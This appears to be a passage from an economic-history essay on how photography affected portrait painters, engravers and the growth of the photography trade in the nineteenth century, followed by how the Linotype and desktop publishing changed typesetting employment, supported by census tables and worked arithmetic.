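The evidence of full order books is weaker. Kruseman was speaking eight years before the carte de visite. Veth wrote 71 years after Daguerre's announcement, too late to tell us about painters who were working at the time. He was also a celebrated portraitist and a respected critic, according to Dordrechts Museum's *The Eye of Jan Veth*, so he could have been turning work away while obscure painters in provincial towns had none.

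Another weakness of Rooseboom's argument from missing complaints is that it depends on how often painters in trouble left a record. Suppose photography ruined 50 of 200 portrait painters, and one in 50 ruined painters left a surviving complaint that blamed photography. We would expect to find one complaint. We would also expect to find one if photography ruined only two of the 200 and half of ruined painters left such a complaint. Unless we know how often painters in trouble left a record, Rooseboom's single case is equally good evidence for both possibilities.

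Portrait painters who lost work to photography probably seldom left a record of it. A portraitist short of sitters had good reason to look busy, and families and museums more often keep the letters of successful painters than those of people who gave up and took another job. A young man who opened a photographic studio in 1855, but would have trained as a portrait painter if he had been starting out in 1825, had no loss to complain of, even though the trade had one fewer painter as a result.

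Painters kept quiet about photography in other ways too. The Amsterdam painter George Hendrik Breitner was a prolific photographer, but this became known only in 1961, nearly forty years after he died. That year the Netherlands Institute for Art History received almost 2,000 of his negatives, according to RKD's *George Hendrik Breitner*. Claude Monet owned at least four cameras, and when somebody suggested he had painted the Houses of Parliament from a photograph, he replied that this was "nobody's business", as Conway Morris recounts. Hiding a tool is different from hiding poverty, but historians who relied on what these two men volunteered would have concluded that they had little to do with photography.

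Rooseboom's *De schaduw van de fotograaf* ("The photographer's shadow", 2006) uses tax accounts and occupational censuses from Amsterdam, The Hague, Rotterdam, Delft and Dordrecht for 1839 to 1889 to study photographers' incomes, social standing, clients and studios. It does not supply the missing figures on portrait painters. Rooseboom calls photography probably the least influential of the century's important inventions, partly because newspapers rarely printed photographs and few people saw any one picture. That is a reasonable point about news and public life, but it matters much less for portraits, because a painter loses a commission when a family goes to a photographer instead, even if the photograph never leaves their home.

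His findings make it unlikely that Dutch portrait painting collapsed suddenly, because someone would surely have remarked on it. But painters, mostly little-known ones, could have lost the cheaper commissions gradually over decades without leaving more evidence than he found.

### Did photography push painting towards abstraction?

Photography may also have changed what painters chose to paint. Oppenheimer's *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age* gives the popular account that once photographers could record appearances, painters were "freed from the burden of realism" and turned to abstraction, expressionism and surrealism. This makes economic sense, because painters competing with cheap, accurate monochrome photographs do better by selling what photographs lack, such as colour and visible brushwork. The Impressionists, who first exhibited together in 1874, sold paintings with both.

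Many painters moved toward realism instead. In the 1880s, when George Eastman was replacing glass plates with film and launching the first Kodak, the most successful painters at the Salon, the official exhibition in Paris, were Naturalists, who aimed to record ordinary life faithfully. An old essay reprinted by Don't Take Pictures as *The Lesson of the Photograph* complained that some painters were trying to rival the camera's accuracy and producing work hardly distinguishable from photographs. *Trompe l'Oeil* notes that scholars have repeatedly connected photography with the nineteenth-century public's taste for realistic pictures. So writers have used photography to explain both the appetite for realism and the move away from it. Both explanations could be true of different painters, but then photography alone can't explain why Monet moved away from realism and the Naturalists didn't.

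The style of the paintings is suggestive evidence at best that photography influenced painters. Menick notes that painters began to crop figures at the edge of the canvas and to use lopsided compositions, as photographers did. Springer, in *Nineteenth-Century Painting and Photography*, compares a view of the Seine that Armand Guillaumin painted in 1875 with an earlier photograph by Gustave Le Gray from a similar spot. The likeness is striking, but Springer says Guillaumin may not have consciously drawn on a photograph, and that Japanese woodblock prints also had flattened forms and skewed perspective. The influence may also have run partly from painting to photography. Galassi (1981), in *Before Photography*, looked for the origins of photography in painting, when they were usually studied mainly as a matter of science. If painters were already composing scenes like photographs before 1839,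 the cropped figures in later paintings need not have come from photography.

Edgar Degas was an early buyer of a portable Kodak, but he cannot have learned his style from it. Eastman launched the camera in 1888, two years after the Impressionists' last group exhibition, and Degas was already known for that style by then. Abstract painting arrived around 1910, seventy years after Daguerre, when painters had much besides photography to react against.

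The economist David Galenson, and separately Federico Etro, Silvia Marchesi and Elena Stepanova, attribute the rise of Impressionism to the end of the Salon's control over the art market. A jury chose the pictures for the Salon, and a painter it refused had few other ways to reach buyers. The Impressionists opened their own exhibition in 1874, and the French state gave up running the Salon at the start of the 1880s. Painters could then profit from a style that the jury disliked. This explains the timing better than photography does, because photographs had been on sale for thirty years before the Impressionists found a market. It doesn't explain why painters wanted to work in that style in the first place, and photography could still be part of the reason.

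Cuypers (2012), in *Depending on the State or Plodding along in Misery*, treats it as a preconception, which historians keep repeating, that the Académie and its Salons dominated French art until dealers and critics gradually took over. On this view, there was more continuity than disruption, and the Salon's loss of control would explain less than the economists think.

Whichever side is right, the argument is about a small group of innovators. Most people who commissioned a portrait still wanted it to look like the sitter, so a portraitist who had lost his customers to a photography studio could not win them back by painting landscapes in a new style.

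### Which portraits lost their customers

Price probably decided who lost work. Before photography, painted portraits were for the wealthy, and photographic shops spread so fast because they served families who could not afford a painted portrait, according to *Pictorialism and Late Victorian Photography*. As with miniatures, the painters in danger were those who sold small, cheap likenesses to people who could barely afford a painting. Between 1840 and 1870, Edinburgh lost most of its miniature painters but only two of its 26 portrait painters.

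There is no good evidence that painters at the expensive end of the market lost work. Rich sitters could easily afford both a photograph and a painting, and many disliked their photographs. Charles Darwin wrote that if he really looked as bad as his photograph, it was surprising that he had a single friend. Robert Louis Stevenson dreaded a photograph before it was taken, sure that it would not be like him. Brevern, who tells both stories, cautions that portraits offended sitters long before photography, so hiring a painter did not guarantee satisfaction either. But a painter could alter a face at the sitter's request, and an oil portrait displayed its owner's wealth in a way that a shilling print could not.

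The effect on the middle of the market is the hardest to judge. Local portraitists there painted merchants, ministers and their wives, who could plausibly have chosen a photograph enlarged and finished in oils instead. The Dutch painter of 1874 may have been one of these portraitists, and so may the twelve who disappeared from Edinburgh's portrait heading in the 1890s. Most such painters seem to have stayed in business for at least forty years after 1839, though some may have had to cut their fees or spend half the week colouring photographs for a local studio.

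## How large did the photography trade become, and which trades rose or fell with it?

Photographers won customers on a scale that painters never had, and in England most of this happened within ten years. The census of England and Wales counted 45 photographers in 1851 and 2,534 in 1861, more than the 2,202 actors in the tables that Ditto Books reproduces. American officials counted 3,154 daguerreotypists and photographers in 1860, compared with 2,994 editors and 627 authors and reporters, according to Purple Motes' *rapid rise of commercial photography*.

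### The trade from 1850 to 1910

Jay (1982), a historian of photography, compiled a longer series from the censuses and separated men from women. His English totals are 51 for 1851 and 2,957 for 1861, a little higher than the official ones. He warns that later editions of the census reports often rearranged the figures. The gap of 17 per cent is small compared with a rise of more than fiftyfold. For the United States in 1860 he counts only 2,623, perhaps because officials that year listed daguerreotypists and photographers under separate headings.

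The English figures below are Jay's. The American totals for 1870 to 1900 come from dividing Jay's number of women in the trade by the percentage of the trade that was female. The 1910 figure comes from a rounded U.S. Census Bureau series, which gives 25,000 for 1900 and so seems to run slightly lower than Jay's. American censuses took place a year before the English ones.

| Census | England and Wales | Women's share | Photographers per million people | United States | Women's share |
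|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850/51 | 51 | 2% | 3 | nearly 700 | not recorded |
| 1860/61 | 2,957 | 5.7% | 147 | 3,154 | not recorded |
| 1870/71 | 4,715 | 14.7% | 208 | about 7,000 | 2.6% |
| 1880/81 | 6,661 | 19.7% | 256 | about 9,800 | 4.6% |
| 1890/91 | about 10,550 | 23.4% | 364 | about 20,100 | 8.9% |
| 1900/01 | 14,999 | 25.7% | 461 | about 26,900 | 13.3% |
| 1910/11 | 16,915 | 29.7% | 469 | about 30,000 | no figure |

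Small movements in this table mean little because, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930*, many occupation counts from before 1910 are only roughly comparable with later ones. But in both countries the trade grew much faster than the population until about 1900 and then stopped doing so. The English figure hardly moved between 1901 and 1911, and in the Census Bureau's own series the American one went from 328 photographers per million people in 1900 to 325 in 1910.

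Jay blames patents for the slow start in England. Daguerre let the rest of the world use his process freely but patented it in England, where a licence cost about £200, or six years' wages for a semi-skilled worker. Talbot charged for his paper process too, and sued photographers who didn't pay. He also claimed that his patent covered the collodion process, a way of making negatives on glass that Frederick Scott Archer had published in 1851 for anyone to use. In December 1854 a London photographer, Silvester Laroche, beat Talbot in court, and the trade boomed.

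Neither Daguerre's patent nor Talbot's paper patent applied in Scotland, yet Edinburgh's trade also started slowly and boomed in the 1850s. The city's directory listed only two photographers in 1850 and 27 in 1860. This suggests that the new collodion process mattered more than the court case. Americans, however, could practise without restraint, and in 1850 they had about ten times as many photographers per head as the English. The patents probably delayed the English trade by several years, but collodion would have set off a boom anyway.

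### How a likeness became cheap

A miniaturist spent about 30 hours on a portrait. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Daguerreian Age in France*, Daguerre at first thought his process too slow for portraits, but within months others had cut the exposure from minutes to seconds. The faster process removed most of the labour, but a sitter who wanted portraits for six relatives still had to pay for six plates.

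The later savings are easier to follow with a little arithmetic. Let S be what a studio spends on one sitting, including the operator's time, the plate and a share of the rent. Let c be the cost of making one more copy, and n the number of copies the sitter takes. Then

cost per likeness = S/n + c

A daguerreotype exposure produced one picture, so n is always 1. From the early 1850s a photographer could instead coat a sheet of glass with collodion, expose it while wet, and make as many paper prints from the negative as the customer wanted. Suppose the sitting costs ten shillings (S) and each print costs sixpence (c). These figures are invented, and chosen so that a dozen prints cost what Disdéri charged. One print then costs 10s 6d, while a dozen cost 16 shillings, or 1s 4d each, because the cost of the sitting is spread over twelve pictures.

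The carte de visite reduced both parts of the sum. Disdéri's camera put eight small pictures on one plate, so a sitter could have several poses on a single plate. The printer made eight pictures in the time it took to handle one sheet of paper, and an assistant cut them apart and pasted them onto cards. The labour in c fell to perhaps an eighth, plus the cutting and pasting.

In Paris, a single print cost 50 to 100 francs before Disdéri began to charge 20 francs for twelve much smaller ones. The price per picture therefore fell by 97 or 98 per cent, but the least a customer could spend fell by only 60 to 80 per cent. The second figure mattered more to families deciding whether they could afford a portrait at all.

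The shilling portrait was a cheaper way to be photographed than the carte. In April 1857, before the carte had caught on in England, the critic Lady Elizabeth Eastlake wrote that photographers on every great thoroughfare in London were making likenesses of servants for a shilling. These were probably one-off pictures on glass, which needed no printing. *The Commodification of the Celebrity Portrait* (Lamb, 2019) describes a wide middle-class market for celebrity cartes. The poorest customers had probably already come to photography through the shilling portrait, and the carte made extra copies cheap.

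Cheap copies turned some photographers into publishers. In August 1860 John Mayall announced that he had the Queen's permission to publish a series of royal portraits, and studios were soon paying well-known people for the right to sell their portraits. When a studio sells thousands of prints from one sitting, the sitting adds almost nothing to the cost of each card, which is little more than the cost of paper, chemicals and pasting.

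Few people had foreseen this. In 1854, the year of Disdéri's patent, the French critic Marc-Antoine Gaudin argued that portraits were unsuited to mass production because hardly anyone outside the sitter's family would want one (Rosen, *The Printed Photograph and the Logic of Progress in Nineteenth-Century France*). He was right about nearly all sitters, but portraits of famous people did find buyers outside their families.

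### Where the customers came from

Parisian platemakers used more than five and a half tons of silver in one year, from which the Metropolitan Museum of Art infers that photographers made millions of daguerreotypes, most of them portraits. The inference is reasonable, since that much silver would cover roughly two and a half million plates at two grams each, or about a million at five grams. Some plates presumably went abroad or failed in the camera, so there were fewer French sitters than plates.

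Former customers of painters can have made up only a small part of this market. If each of Jay's 2,957 photographers in 1861 took just one sitter per working day, compared with the 18 or so that a busy daguerreotypist in Baltimore claimed to manage, they would have served nearly 900,000 sitters that year. Painting that many portraits would have taken about 8,900 miniaturists finishing 100 each, but the whole country had only 5,490 painters of every kind. Even with half as many sittings, to allow for assistants who never worked a camera, the work would have taken over 4,000 miniaturists. Before photography, Edinburgh had only twelve listed miniaturists.

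Most of these customers had never before owned a realistic picture of themselves, though "first-time buyers" is slightly too strong a name for them. Some had bought a cheaper likeness, such as a silhouette cut from black paper. Silhouette cutters lost their trade to the camera too. By the late 1860s many customers must also have been coming back for a second or third portrait. Eastlake thought photography had proved that large numbers of people with no interest in art wanted portraits.

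Pritchard (2010) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the equipment trade in *The development and growth of British photographic manufacturing and retailing 1839-1914*. He argues that technical changes released hidden demand three times, through portrait photographers in the early 1850s, from serious amateurs in the 1870s, and from snapshot takers in the 1890s.

### The work around the studio

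Eastlake wrote in 1857 that tens of thousands of people worked in photography, especially if one included the sellers of materials. The 1861 census counted fewer than 3,000 photographers. She may have exaggerated, but the census also missed many people. Jay mentions blacksmiths, hat-makers and dentists who took photographs on the side, whom clerks recorded under their other trade. He also mentions amateurs who sold prints through stationers.

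Jay also believes that clerks put women who printed, coloured or mounted photographs under other headings. But the official heading in 1861 covered photographic artists "and assistants", and Jay concedes that the figures include some studio workers. The count is therefore too low for the whole industry and somewhat too high for camera operators.

Colouring and finishing were the best-paid of the new jobs. Eastlake reported that every notable studio employed artists for this work at no less than £1 a day. Over 300 working days that comes to £300 a year, about nine times the semi-skilled wage implied by Jay's comparison with the licence fee. Eastlake's figure applies to the leading London studios, and a retoucher in a small town surely earned much less.

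Cartes de visite brought humbler work but much more of it, because workers had to print, wash, trim and paste each one. Most studios had their name and address printed on the back of the card, which gave lithographers orders, and families bought albums for their collections. In Edinburgh the number of engravers and lithographic printers rose from 74 in 1860 to 113 in 1880, although photographic mounts can account for only a little of that increase.

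According to Pritchard, studios first bought their cameras and chemicals from opticians, chemists and "philosophical instrument makers", who built scientific apparatus. Specialist manufacturers then appeared, and their number grew dramatically from the late 1870s. One reason was the dry plate, a glass plate coated in a factory. Photographers who used dry plates no longer had to prepare each one just before the exposure, so part of the studio's work moved to factories such as Ilford's. By about 1905 the Boots chain of chemists had a price list for its photographic department, and the London store Benetfink was issuing a catalogue of cameras.

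Women gained many of the new jobs in photography. Jay found only one woman photographer working in England in 1851, a Miss Wigley of Fleet Street. By 1911 there were 5,016. Women filled about 35 per cent of the jobs that the English trade added between 1861 and 1911, and 61 per cent of those it added after 1901, when the number of men had almost stopped growing.

Jay's figures show that women already made up a fifth of England's photography trade in 1881, after three decades of messy wet plates. This rules out, for England, the common claim among historians that the convenience of the dry plate, around 1880, brought women into photography. That explanation fits the United States better, where the number of women in the trade grew eightfold between 1880 and 1900. Jay objects that men entered even faster in those decades, but this is true only in absolute numbers, since the number of American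 men rose about two and a half times.

The women's jobs are harder to determine. Jay cites nineteenth-century reports that women commonly owned studios or worked as operators in large ones. But the heading also included some assistants, so part of the rise may reflect women hired to print and retouch, probably at lower pay than camera operators.

### Too many studios

A growing trade did not guarantee a good living. Jensen's *Suicidal Competition* takes its title from a phrase that American photographers routinely used about their business between about 1860 and the mid-1880s. Rivals cut prices until they made no profit. Training took only a few weeks and a first camera was affordable, so high earnings quickly attracted newcomers. The number of American photographers tripled between 1860 and 1880, while the population grew by about 60 per cent.

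The number of studios grew even faster in the seaside town of Brighton, which had around 16 in 1858, 21 in 1862 and 37 in 1867, at the height of the carte craze, according to Spartacus Educational. Unless total takings more than doubled in those nine years, the average studio took in less money in 1867 than in 1858.

Photographers also lost work to newer kinds of photography. Saretzky (2024), in *Rockwood, Fredricks, and Early Cartes de Visite in the United States*, found that the number of daguerreotypists in New York fell significantly between 1859 and 1860. The big Broadway galleries, including Mathew Brady's, had started with daguerreotypes and moved on to paper photographs. Small operators who knew only how to make daguerreotypes were in the same position as painters of miniatures. Suppliers could sell to whichever studios succeeded, and a journal of the time described them as "quite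 cheerful" about the new fashion.

### Did the Kodak ruin the studios?

George Eastman's Kodak of 1888 cost $25 and came loaded with a roll of film for 100 pictures. When the roll was full, the owner posted the whole camera back to the company, which developed and printed the pictures and put in a new roll. The one-dollar Brownie followed in 1900. People could now photograph a child or a holiday without a studio, a darkroom or any knowledge of chemistry.

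EdinPhoto's counts of businesses in Edinburgh directories show what happened to the city's photographers and some related trades.

| Year | Photographers | Opticians, instrument makers and chemical dealers | Engravers and lithographic printers | Printers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 0 | 10 | 49 | 61 |
| 1850 | 2 | 9 | 70 | 85 |
| 1860 | 27 | 12 | 74 | 63 |
| 1870 | 41 | 14 | 83 | 76 |
| 1880 | 43 | 19 | 113 | 99 |
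| 1890 | 52 | 29 | 119 | 125 |
| 1900 | 57 | 43 | 116 | 140 |
| 1910 | 63 | 60 | 103 | 137 |
| 1920 | 56 | 39 | 69 | 115 |
| 1930 | 27 | 10 | 36 | 110 |
| 1940 | 22 | 14 | 25 | 92 |

The number of photographers rose in the 1890s everywhere that has a count, by 10 per cent in Edinburgh and by 42 per cent in England and Wales, which suggests that amateurs with Kodaks did not quickly take the studios' customers. Most early snapshots were probably of things nobody would have hired a professional to photograph, such as a picnic or a baby on a beach. They enlarged the market for pictures, much as the shilling portrait had done, and a family could own a camera and still go to the studio for a wedding.

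The Brownie fits the timing better. In the ten years after it went on sale, the number of photographers stopped growing faster than the population in both Britain and the United States. But the same slowdown would have happened without the Brownie if most people who wanted a studio portrait already had one. National totals can't separate the two causes. Comparing camera sales and studio closures town by town might, but the censuses record only the photographers.

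The number of photography studios in Edinburgh more than halved in the 1920s, from 56 to 27. This was over thirty years after the first Kodak, and the city's other small trades were declining too. Between 1910 and 1940, boot and shoe makers and saddlers lost about two thirds of their businesses, as photographers did. Small businesses of all kinds were giving way to larger firms, and the directories may have become less complete. In the 1920s alone, though, shoemakers' businesses fell by only 22 per cent, and cheap cameras could explain why photographers did much worse.

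In the suppliers' column, Edinburgh's opticians, instrument makers and chemical dealers fell from 60 in 1910 to 10 in 1930, although shops should have been selling more film if amateurs were taking over picture-making. Part of the decline occurred because film sales had moved to ordinary chemists, department stores and Kodak's own shops, one of which opened in London's Brompton Road in 1900. Most of these businesses would have appeared under other headings. The suppliers' heading also included opticians who sold only spectacles, so it was never a precise measure of photographic supplies.

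Factories took over some of the darkroom work that studio assistants had once done, and the people doing it were no longer counted as photographers. Kodak's factory at Harrow, which opened in 1891, had galleries for printing, a room for washing prints and another for retouching negatives.

In the United States, where Eastman first sold his cameras and studio photographers should have suffered most, the Census Bureau's series shows 30,000 photographers in 1910, 29,000 in 1920, 33,000 in 1930 and 38,000 in 1940. Relative to population, the number fell from 325 per million in 1910 to 269 in 1930. These totals include people who photographed for newspapers, advertisers and manufacturers, so portrait studios may have shrunk even as the total grew. Cheap cameras most likely took a good share of informal family portraits after 1900 and stopped the studios from growing, but the evidence that they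 destroyed the studio trade by themselves is weak.

### Wood engravers and the halftone

Newspapers and magazines gave photographers new work only once they could print photographs without a wood engraver. A printing press either puts ink on the paper or leaves it bare, so it cannot print a true grey. An engraver turned a picture into fine lines by cutting away the wood between them, and left the lines as high as the type so that the printer could print the block and the text together. For decades, a magazine that wanted to publish a photograph had to pay somebody to copy it this way.

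Rosen describes several attempts by French inventors in the 1850s to remove this step. They had a strong commercial reason, since large art photographs sold for 50 to 100 francs while a popular lithograph cost a franc or less. In 1854 a society that promoted French industry recommended photogravure, which etches a photograph into a metal plate and prints it in ink. One plate could give 3,000 prints, whereas ordinary photographs on silvered paper were expensive and uneven, and could change with time.

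Photogravure holds its ink in hollows, and lithography prints from a flat stone, so neither could easily share a press with raised type. The photographic journal *La Lumière* published trial pictures in 1854 and 1855. One was only three inches by four, and the printer had to print it before the text. Another, by Charles Nègre, took specialised skill and a lot of time, and its middle greys came out badly. Louis-Désiré Blanquart-Évrard, a photographer who ran a printing works, sent instructions for gluing his photograph to the page. In December 1855 a printer called Dumont turned a photograph into a block that would print with type, but newspapers went on using engravers for another generation.

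The halftone process let printers reproduce shades of grey. A technician photographed the picture through a screen of fine lines, which broke it into dots that were large in the shadows and small in the light areas. Acid then ate away the metal between the dots, leaving a raised block that could be printed alongside type. At a normal reading distance, the eye blended the dots into greys. Frederic Ives received an American patent for one version in 1881, and the process spread through the press in the 1890s. It created a new occupation, the photo-engraver, who used a camera and acid to do what wood engravers had done by hand.

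Photography's effect on engravers therefore changed over time. If English census officials were right to blame it for the small fall before 1861, the engravers who lost work were probably those who made portraits and copies of paintings for sale as single prints, which photographs could replace. Engravers for the illustrated papers were getting photographs to copy, and photography posed little threat to them until the 1880s.

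It is hard to establish how many wood engravers lost their work after that, because the counts combine them with others, such as lithographic printers in Edinburgh. The number of Edinburgh businesses under that combined heading fell from 119 in 1890 to 103 in 1910, while the number of printers rose from 125 to 137. The drop could be chance, but a decline while printing was growing is what one would expect if halftone blocks were replacing engraved ones. From 1910 to 1940, the number of engraving and lithography businesses fell by three quarters and the number of printing businesses by a third. Wood engraving for the press was largely over by then, so most of that fall must have other causes.

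Photo-engraving was well established in the United States by the middle of the twentieth century. The country had about 28,000 photo-engravers and lithographers and 12,000 other engravers in 1960, and about 33,000 and 9,000 in 1970. The first group includes lithographers who did not work with halftone blocks, and the second includes people who engraved metal and jewellery rather than pictures for the press.

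## What happened to typesetters, from the Linotype to desktop publishing?

Halftone blocks let newspapers print photographs beside type, but compositors still had to set the type. In the 1890s Linotype machines took over most newspaper typesetting, and after a few bad years the trade employed more people than before. From the mid-1980s personal computers took over the work, and the occupation has almost disappeared. Typesetting became much cheaper both times, so the lower cost alone cannot explain why employment grew after the Linotype and shrank after the personal computer.

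### From the composing stick to the Linotype

In a hand-setting shop, compositors picked individual metal letters out of a case of small compartments and lined them up in a hand-held tray called a composing stick. When a line was nearly full, they adjusted the spaces between the words until it fitted the column exactly. They then moved the lines into a page-sized frame, took a proof and corrected it. After the print run, somebody had to put every letter back in its compartment. This job, called distribution, took about a fifth of the total time, according to Kjaer's *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (1929), a survey for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Presses became very fast during the nineteenth century, but typesetting stayed slow (Library of Congress, 2022).

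On a Linotype, each keystroke released a brass mould for one letter. Once the moulds for a line were in place, wedges between the words pushed them apart until the line filled the column. The machine then cast the whole line in molten metal as one solid bar and returned the moulds to their store. Printers melted the bars down after use, so nobody had to sort the letters afterwards. Like hand compositors, operators had to read bad handwriting and to spell, punctuate and divide words correctly.

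### How many compositors did the Linotype displace?

The American economist George Barnett made the fullest early study of the harm to hand compositors. His *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) reprinted a 1904 article that estimated how many of them the machines could have replaced. Printers measured type in ems, squares as wide as the type is tall. Hand compositors averaged at most 1,000 ems an hour, while Linotype operators set 4,000 to 6,000. Barnett counted each machine as equal to four hand compositors.

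About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904, and they could do the work of about 36,000 hand compositors. An operator could set as much type in an hour as four hand compositors. Many machines ran for two or three shifts, so there were about three operators for every two machines. Operators worked eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked ten.

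The 1900 census counted 15,875 women among American printers and compositors, about 15 per cent of the total, so the trade had roughly 106,000 people. Typesetting machines could have done the work of a third of them, but the machines needed some 11,000 operators, nearly all of them trained printers. The largest possible net loss was therefore about 25,000 jobs.

The actual loss was smaller. In 1895 the secretary of the New York printers' union reported on 15 offices that had installed 293 Linotypes. These offices employed 1,512 printers before the machines and 968 after, a fall of 36 per cent, or slightly under two jobs per machine. The loss may have been larger, because the offices had also used 396 substitutes, who filled in for absent printers, and the report gives no later figure for them. If none of the substitutes found work, the fall was 49 per cent.

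Printers suffered most between 1894 and 1896, when more than 2,700 new machines reached a trade already short of work in a depression. After that, complaints of displacement in the union's journal became much rarer. Printers and publishers generally believed that by 1900, newspaper offices that had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as before. Barnett concludes that from 1897 growing demand more than made up for the labour the machines saved. But the economy was also recovering in those years, so some of the new work would have come anyway.

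The printers who became machine operators did well. In ten large cities, they earned about 20 per cent more per hour in 1904 than hand compositors had in 1891. They took most of the gain as free time, earning about as much in an eight-hour day as compositors had in ten hours. Their work was also steadier, although operators agreed that it was more exhausting. Many older compositors could not work the machines fast enough, and some left the trade.

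Printers got the Linotype jobs partly because their union insisted that its own members run the machines. Employers without union contracts also hired printers, after trials with untrained operators had gone badly. A Linotype cost nearly the same in interest, rent and power however much it produced, so a slow operator was expensive at any wage. Barnett found that almost everything a hand compositor knew was useful at the keyboard, except the layout of the type case.

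Compositors were also lucky that the Linotype clearly raised sales enough to help them while it was still spreading. Barnett studied three other machines, a planer for building stone and two kinds of bottle-making machine, and none of them clearly did the same. A stone planer did the work of seven or eight stonecutters. The price of Bedford limestone in Chicago fell from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913, but builders did not buy more cut stone, because they were turning to concrete and terra cotta. By 1915 about half of the country's stonecutters had probably lost their jobs.

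### Why cheaper type meant more pages

The savings from the Linotype led to more work partly because publishers had been economising before it arrived. Many had filled their columns with "plate matter", articles that came already cast in metal. Most offices that bought machines gave this up and set their own articles. They also paid for extra typesetting capacity in the last hours before printing, and editors became more willing to throw away articles that had already been set.

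Competition between newspapers did the rest. Let P be the number of pages in an issue, N the number of copies, t the cost of setting one page, and r the cost of paper and printing for one page of one copy. Then

cost of an issue = P × t + P × N × r

An extra page has to be typeset once and printed in every copy, while an extra copy only has to be printed. Cheaper typesetting therefore lowers the cost of adding a page but not the cost of adding a copy. Barnett saw how much this mattered to compositors. If publishers had cut their prices and sold more copies of the same paper, only pressmen would have gained work. Instead, publishers made their newspapers bigger, and compositors had to set every added column.

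The saving was largest for small newspapers, where typesetting could be more than 90 per cent of the labour cost of an issue. Kjaer found that composing rooms working by hand in 1896 needed 385 hours to set four pages of a modern newspaper. By 1926, composing rooms that combined machines with some handwork needed 163. Over the same period, the daily issue of a typical newspaper grew from 12 pages to 36. At those rates, a 12-page paper would have taken 1,155 hours to compose by hand in 1896 and a 36-page paper 1,467 hours in 1926, so total labour grew by about a quarter although each page took less than half as much.

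If we treat labour per page as the price and assume nothing else changed, these figures imply a price elasticity of about 1.3, which is probably too high. Faster presses, cheaper paper and growing advertising also encouraged bigger newspapers, and the typical paper may already have had some Linotypes in 1896. Wages also rose so much that the labour cost of composing four pages went from $83 to $215, so typesetting became cheaper only relative to wages.

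The number of wage earners on American newspapers and periodicals rose by 40 per cent between 1889 and 1919, then fell by 4 per cent by 1923. Kjaer blames mergers and closures for some unemployment after the First World War, though larger newspapers had already replaced part of the lost work.

### Typesetting with light

From the 1950s, printers began to replace metal type with photographs of letters. In a phototypesetting machine, light shone through a small negative of each letter onto photographic paper or film, and lenses changed the letter's size. By the 1970s, a computer decided where to end lines and divide words. The operator typed the text, and the machine produced it in long strips. Another worker cut up the strips and stuck them to a board with the headlines and pictures, a job called paste-up. A camera then photographed the board, and a platemaker used the negative to make the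 printing plate.

Phototypesetting reduced the value of the Linotype operator's experience, because a good typist could learn the keyboard quickly and the computer took over much of the spacing. But few offices could justify buying the machines, so advertising agencies, publishers and designers kept sending their text to specialist firms. The United States had more than 4,000 typesetting firms at their peak around 1990, according to the printing trade website WhatTheyThink.

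Those firms had charged for typing as well as typesetting. Once customers had word processors, they could hand over the text on a disk, and the firms could no longer charge for typing it. Typesetters were therefore losing income before customers could lay out pages themselves.

### What the Macintosh, PageMaker and PostScript changed

The inventions behind desktop publishing came together between 1984 and 1986 as equipment became cheaper and more capable, according to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006). Apple's Macintosh, on sale from 1984, showed a page on screen roughly as it would print. In PageMaker, users could run text into columns and move a picture, and the lines would rearrange around it.

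PostScript described letters as outlines instead of fixed patterns of dots, so the same file could print at 300 dots per inch on an office laser printer and at more than 1,000 on a professional machine. A designer could check the page on the office printer, then send the file to a firm that only had to print it on film.

The biggest saving was probably in corrections, which no longer had to go out to a typesetter. Bessen knew this work firsthand, having written one of the first desktop publishing programs, according to the publicity for Bessen's *Learning by Doing*.

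The table shows where each task went. In practice the old arrangement varied from shop to shop.

| Task | Early 1980s | By the mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the text for the press | Typesetter, from the customer's manuscript | No retyping, because the printer used the author's file |
| Choosing typefaces and sizes | Designer, in written instructions | Designer, on screen |
| Ending lines and dividing words | Typesetting computer and typesetter | Layout software |
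| Putting text and pictures together | Paste-up worker | Designer, editor or office worker |
| Making corrections | Typesetter | Whoever had the file |
| Making plates | Platemaker, using film | Technician, sending the file to a laser |
| Checking the customer's file | No such task | Technician at the printing firm |

Retyping and paste-up disappeared, designers took over the layouts that needed design skill, and typesetters' customers did much of the rest themselves. According to *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, an official US career guide with 2006 figures, office workers were formatting pages at their desks, companies were producing their own newsletters and reports, and newspaper writers and editors were doing more of the composition. The guide concludes that desktop publishing had eliminated most of the older typesetting jobs.

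Compositors kept the work of typesetting after the Linotype arrived because their knowledge made the machine more productive. Layout software did the spacing and word division, and the remaining decisions were about how the page should look, which was already the designer's job. So when people made more pages after 1985, they did not need more typesetters. Offices produced their extra newsletters without using a composing room. The introduction to Brown's *As the Ink Fades* (2017), an interview about the typesetters' unions, describes printing as having moved from the type shop to office workers' desks by the end of the twentieth century.

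### Counting typesetters, desktop publishers and designers

No single American series follows these workers from 1970 to now, because officials kept changing the categories. In an older classification, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *F736 Typesetters and Compositors* puts typesetters among printing machine operators. From 2000 the census grouped the remaining typesetters with other prepress workers, who prepare pages and plates for printing, and counted desktop publishers separately. Most detailed occupations in that census are not comparable with earlier ones, according to the Census Bureau's *The Relationship Between the 1990 Census and Census 2000 Industry and Occupation*. Three people doing similar layout work might therefore count as a production worker, an office worker and a designer.

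In WhatTheyThink's *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, printing industry analyst Joe Webb compared counts from 1987 with counts from about twenty years later. The table sets his counts beside the official ones.

| Group | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in specialist prepress shops, including typesetting firms | 70,000 in 1987 | 25,000 about twenty years later |
| Prepress workers of all kinds, including general printers in small shops | 119,000 in 2006 | 100,000 projected for 2016 |
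| Desktop publishers | 14,600 in 2016 | 8,200 in 2020 and 4,600 in 2025 |
| Employees of graphic design firms | 52,000 in 1987 | 73,000 about twenty years later |
| Freelance graphic designers | about 4,000 in 1987 | 90,000 about twenty years later |

Specialist prepress shops lost 64 per cent of their workers. A shrinking printing industry could not have been the main cause, because the industry grew for most of that time. Employment in American commercial printing rose from about 600,000 in 1987 to almost 830,000 in mid-1998, then fell back below 600,000. Webb argues that desktop publishing, more than the internet, caused this later decline. The timing is evidence against this, since printing employment kept rising for thirteen years after PageMaker appeared and began to fall only once the web was spreading.

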